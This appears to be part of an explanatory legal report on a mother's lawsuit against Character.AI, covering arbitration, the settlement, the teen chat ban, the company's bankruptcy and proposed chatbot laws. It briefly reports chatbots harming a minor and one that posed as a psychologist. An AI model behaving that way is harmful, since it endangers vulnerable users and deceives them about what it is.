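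The California Supreme Court rejected that distinction for wilful injury in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* on 24 April 2025, the day after Payne's order. VanLaw manufactured a barbecue sauce that New England Country Foods sold to the grocery chain Trader Joe's. New England accused VanLaw of trying to take over the business by offering to copy the sauce. Their contract limited the damages either company could claim. The court held that section 1668 does not allow such limits on damages for wilful injury, even between two businesses.

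Doe accuses Character.AI of intentionally inflicting emotional distress, so the cap would probably have failed if she had proved that claim. The cap was more likely to hold against her negligence claim, because California generally lets people limit their liability for ordinary carelessness, though courts make exceptions for contracts that affect the public interest.

*Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964) gave her strict liability claims some protection. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that a car dealer could not use its sales contract to avoid strict liability for a defective car. But Doe would first have had to establish that a chatbot app is a product, which AI companies dispute.

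More simply, if J.F. could disaffirm the contract because of his age, the cap would no longer apply, whichever claim Doe proved. But under the company's position on arbitration, an arbitrator would also have decided whether he could do so, and courts can rarely overturn an arbitrator's decision just because it gets the law wrong.

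## What did the arbitrator decide, and what became of the case and her proposals?

An arbitrator ruled for J.F. in the autumn of 2025, and the federal court reopened his lawsuit that October. About eleven weeks later, the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy nine months after that.

### The arbitration

Doe told the Senate that Character.AI had refused to take part in the arbitration it demanded. In her later written answers to Booker, which the Senate Judiciary Committee published, she made a narrower complaint, that the company "delayed payment of arbitrator fees". Both statements may describe the same events, because JAMS, the arbitration firm named in the terms, bills the company for most of the fees in consumer cases, and a case can stall until the company pays. But paying late is different from refusing to take part, and the written answers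 are probably more careful because Doe's lawyers signed them.

Under California law, which governs the terms, a consumer can leave arbitration and return to court if the company pays its arbitration fees more than 30 days late. In August 2025 the California Supreme Court narrowed this rule in *Hohenshelt v. Superior Court*, so that a company generally loses its right to arbitrate only if the delay was wilful, grossly negligent or fraudulent. Doe does not say in her answers how late Character.AI paid or whether her lawyers tried to use the rule.

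She was angrier about J.F.'s deposition, in which he was questioned for at most ten minutes while in residential treatment. Doe called it traumatising in her answers and took it as a sign that Character.AI was using the process to abuse the family.

The company may have had a legitimate reason to question J.F. It had argued that minors cannot cancel a contract with a service they keep using, and it suspected that he had accounts it had not found. He was the obvious person to ask, but a few questions might have been enough, and given his condition, that is a reason to have asked them in writing. Only Doe's side has described the deposition, so it is unclear whether anyone proposed a gentler alternative.

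### The ruling for J.F.

The arbitrator probably ruled in the second half of September 2025. Doe did not mention a ruling at the hearing on 16 September, but by 1 October one of the two Texas families had told the court about a "partial arbitral award", according to Mealey's, a legal news service, in *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (2025). A partial award settles some issues and leaves others open. The family asked the court to lift the stay on its lawsuit, and a magistrate judge agreed, as Mealey's reported on 21 October in *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). Neither notice names the family, but Doe's answers show it was hers.

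The accounts of the ruling differ. Doe said in her answers that the arbitrator found the clause "not enforceable against my son", which would probably mean that J.F.'s age defeated it. Mealey's reported that the arbitrator found the claims to be outside the arbitration provision, in which case the clause could have been valid but not have covered this kind of dispute.

Doe's version is more likely, because the clause is broad enough to cover almost any injury claim and the families had gone to arbitration to argue that it could not bind children. Mealey's may have been loosely paraphrasing a finding that the claims were "not subject to arbitration", a phrase that also appears in Doe's answers. Only the wording of the award would settle the point. Even if Doe is right, an arbitrator's ruling does not bind judges in other families' cases.

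The order lifted the stay for only one child, so B.R.'s claims apparently remained on hold. The company had a stronger argument against her, because someone had used her account three weeks after the suit began. That may explain why the two cases separated, but neither notice gives a reason.

### Doe's case against arbitration

In her answers, Doe lists a quicker result and lower legal costs as possible advantages of arbitration. She got neither, because the arbitrator decided only whether the case belonged in arbitration. She returned to court, in her words, "starting where we would have started" if the company had never asked for arbitration.

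She puts the delay at almost a year, counting from the filing of the lawsuit in December 2024. The stay itself lasted about six months, from 23 April to October 2025, and an appeal could have taken longer. Six months is still a long time for a family with a child in psychiatric care, and the stay ended without a ruling on whether the app had harmed him.

Her objection that the defendant company typically selects the arbitrator is weaker. Character.AI did choose the arbitration firm, JAMS, when it wrote the terms, but JAMS's standards for consumer cases require a neutral arbitrator and give the consumer a say in who it is. A company that brings a firm repeated business may still have an advantage, though in this case the arbitrator ruled against Character.AI.

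Doe also objects that arbitration decisions are final and "unappealable". Courts can overturn them, but only for a few reasons, such as fraud or bias. Finality helped her, however, because it spared her the long appeal she had feared would follow a judge's ruling in her favour.

Her best argument against forced arbitration is its secrecy. Hearings and evidence are usually private, and a company facing many similar complaints benefits when each family has to start without knowing what earlier families found. A public trial would have tested whether the chatbots caused J.F.'s crisis. But returning to court does not guarantee that the public will learn anything, because the parties can settle confidentially before trial.

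### The settlement

On 6 January 2026 the parties to the Texas suit jointly asked the court to pause it because they had reached a settlement, according to Mealey's *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (2026). They said the settlement would probably resolve similar cases too. Their request confirms that Doe's case was part of the wider deal with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The deal also covered Garcia's lawsuit and others in New York and Colorado, as Duffy reported for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court papers did not disclose the terms, and judges still had to approve them, according to the Associated Press (2026).

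Courts review children's settlements to make sure they serve the child's interests and not just those of the parents or lawyers. B.R. was still a child and would have needed that protection. J.F. was 17 when the suit began, so he had turned 18 by the time of the settlement, and his age may no longer have required court approval.

It is unclear whether a Texas judge approved the settlement, whether the families received any money, or when the case formally closed. Tech Justice Law's page on the case listed no outcome as of June 2026. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that the parties in Colorado had signed their agreements by 31 July but were still waiting for judges to approve them. The process there had already taken more than six months.

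About a week after the deal became public, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the groups representing Doe, issued a joint statement that, according to Duffy, praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. About three months earlier, the law center's Matthew Bergman had signed Doe's answers, which called the app's content filter "a measure designed to look like intervention". The company had restricted teenagers' chats in the meantime, which may partly explain the change in tone. But the statement followed a settlement, so it is weak evidence that the app had become safe.

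### The ban on open-ended chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The ban took full effect on 25 November. The company also introduced a system to estimate or verify users' ages, because children could easily avoid a ban that relied only on the age they typed in.

Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the company said the ban set "a precedent that prioritizes teen safety". The families' lawyers told Nolan's magazine, Fortune, that they worried about how the ban would work and what would happen to teenagers who suddenly lost characters they depended on. J.F.'s attachment to the chatbots, as Doe's complaint describes it, suggests that such a sudden loss was a real risk to teenagers.

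The announcement came six weeks after Doe testified, but the company was also under pressure from other families' lawsuits and from the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which was investigating how chatbots affect children. The company referred to "questions that have been raised" about how teenagers use the technology, but did not mention Doe or the hearing.

### What bankruptcy does to the families' claims

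When Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 in October 2026, it blamed its high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The lawsuits were probably not the main problem, because the app would have lost heavily without them. The company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites 404 Media's report on the chief executive's court declaration.

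A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company, and its creditors submit claims to the bankruptcy court. Lenders with collateral are generally paid first from that property. The costs of the bankruptcy and certain priority debts are paid before ordinary unsecured claims, which share whatever is left. An unpaid personal injury settlement would normally be an ordinary unsecured claim. If Character.AI filed for bankruptcy while it still owed the Texas families money, they might receive only part of it.

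Google and the founders did not file for bankruptcy with the company, so any payments they had promised under the settlement would still be due. Insurance might also cover some of what Character.AI owed. Without the settlement terms, it is impossible to say how much the families could lose.

The sale may not leave much for them. The winning bid for the app includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). With Disney's $20 million, the total is $44.7 million, which would cover about five months of the $8 million to $9 million a month the company said it was losing.

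Character.AI asked the bankruptcy court to let it sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, the buyer will generally not be responsible for injuries that happened before the sale, and people with such claims will have to seek payment from the bankrupt company. The app will stay online under new owners, despite Doe's request that a court shut it down.

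The company expects to complete the sales around 31 December if Judge Brendan Shannon approves them, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. If the deal for the app fails, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy it.

A coalition of 42 state attorneys general has objected to the sale. According to The News International, they want the buyer to keep Character.AI's original privacy promises and want limits on the transfer or resale of sensitive chats. The News International also says the company holds data on about 21 million US accounts, more than two million of them belonging to minors. Doe had raised a related concern in her answers to Booker. She said companies call users' personal information "proprietary data" and give users no meaningful way to assert their privacy rights.

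The company can keep its promise not to transfer under-18 accounts only if it knows which users are children. The promise also may not protect someone like J.F., because he was a minor when he wrote his chats but is now an adult.

### Texas's own action

Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton had begun investigating Character.AI before Doe testified. On 12 December 2024, three days after she sued, he announced an inquiry into the company and 14 others over children's privacy and safety. In August 2025 he opened another into Character.AI and Meta over whether they had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. The chatbot that called itself a psychologist in J.F.'s chats is an example of that concern. Opening an investigation does not mean the state has found a violation.

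Texas also passed an AI law in June 2025, which took effect in January 2026. It bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so a parent like Doe could not sue under it. It would also be hard to apply to her son's case, because the chats do not show that anyone at Character.AI intended them to harm him.

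### Her proposals in Congress

Two Senate bills from the autumn of 2025 match some of what Doe asked for. The descriptions below are of the bills as introduced, and Congress may have changed the wording since.

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act on 29 September, 13 days after the hearing. It addresses Doe's request for clear liability by treating AI systems as products and letting people sue in federal court when a defective one harms them. Under the bill, companies could no longer defend themselves by arguing that AI is a service. Families would still have to prove that a defect caused the injury, which is the most uncertain part of Doe's case.

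The bill also restricts contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit an AI developer's liability. A $100 cap on compensation for an injured child looks like the kind of term it is meant to stop. This restriction would protect families only if the final wording covers a company's contracts with its users, not just those with other businesses.

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October. It requires chatbot companies to verify users' ages, bans AI companions for minors, and creates criminal penalties for companies that knowingly or recklessly offer chatbots that encourage suicide or draw minors into sexual conduct. The ban goes further than Doe's proposals at the hearing, but the bill does not require safety testing before release, which was the reform she most wanted.

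The Kids Online Safety Act, the best-known children's online safety bill, might not have helped J.F. Its main duties apply to services such as social media, video games and messaging apps, so it is unclear how far they would cover a chatbot app. Doe wanted Congress to close this gap. The Senate passed the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it before that Congress ended, and its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025.

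### A ban on forced arbitration

In 2022 Congress gave people the right to reject forced arbitration in sexual assault and harassment disputes. A broader bill, the FAIR Act, would ban arbitration clauses in consumer contracts, including terms like the ones J.F. accepted. The House passed versions of it in 2019 and 2022, but the Senate did not.

Doe needs Congress to enact the ban because states have little power to do so themselves. The Federal Arbitration Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration agreements, although it leaves in place general contract rules such as a minor's right to disaffirm contracts. In her answers, Doe says a federal ban would "clarify what is already legally true in most states". It could also spare children from having to argue in arbitration that they should not be there.

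A ban covering only clauses that children accept would leave a gap, because parents can sign for them. In July 2026, a federal court in northern Texas held that parents could bind their children to arbitration in a case against the United States Fencing Association (Volker, 2026, *Arbitration in the Fifth*). The court relied partly on estoppel, the principle that someone who takes a contract's benefits cannot reject its burdens.

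This creates a problem for another of Doe's proposals, that companies get a parent's consent before a child uses an AI product. A parent who signs a consent form with an arbitration clause may give up the child's access to court. J.F.'s parents had not agreed to anything, which made his case easier. A law requiring parental consent would need to state that consent to the app is not consent to arbitration.

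### State chatbot laws

California and New York have acted on some of Doe's concerns. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires companies to have a procedure for detecting signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and directing users to crisis services. Companies must also regularly remind users that they are not talking to a person.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and has similar requirements. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to prevent certain sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

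Neither law requires the independent certification that Doe asked for, and neither would have alerted her when J.F. began talking about self-harm. New York enacted its law in the spring of 2025, and California's legislature passed SB 243 a few days before she testified, so her testimony did not bring about either law. California's governor signed SB 243 in October.
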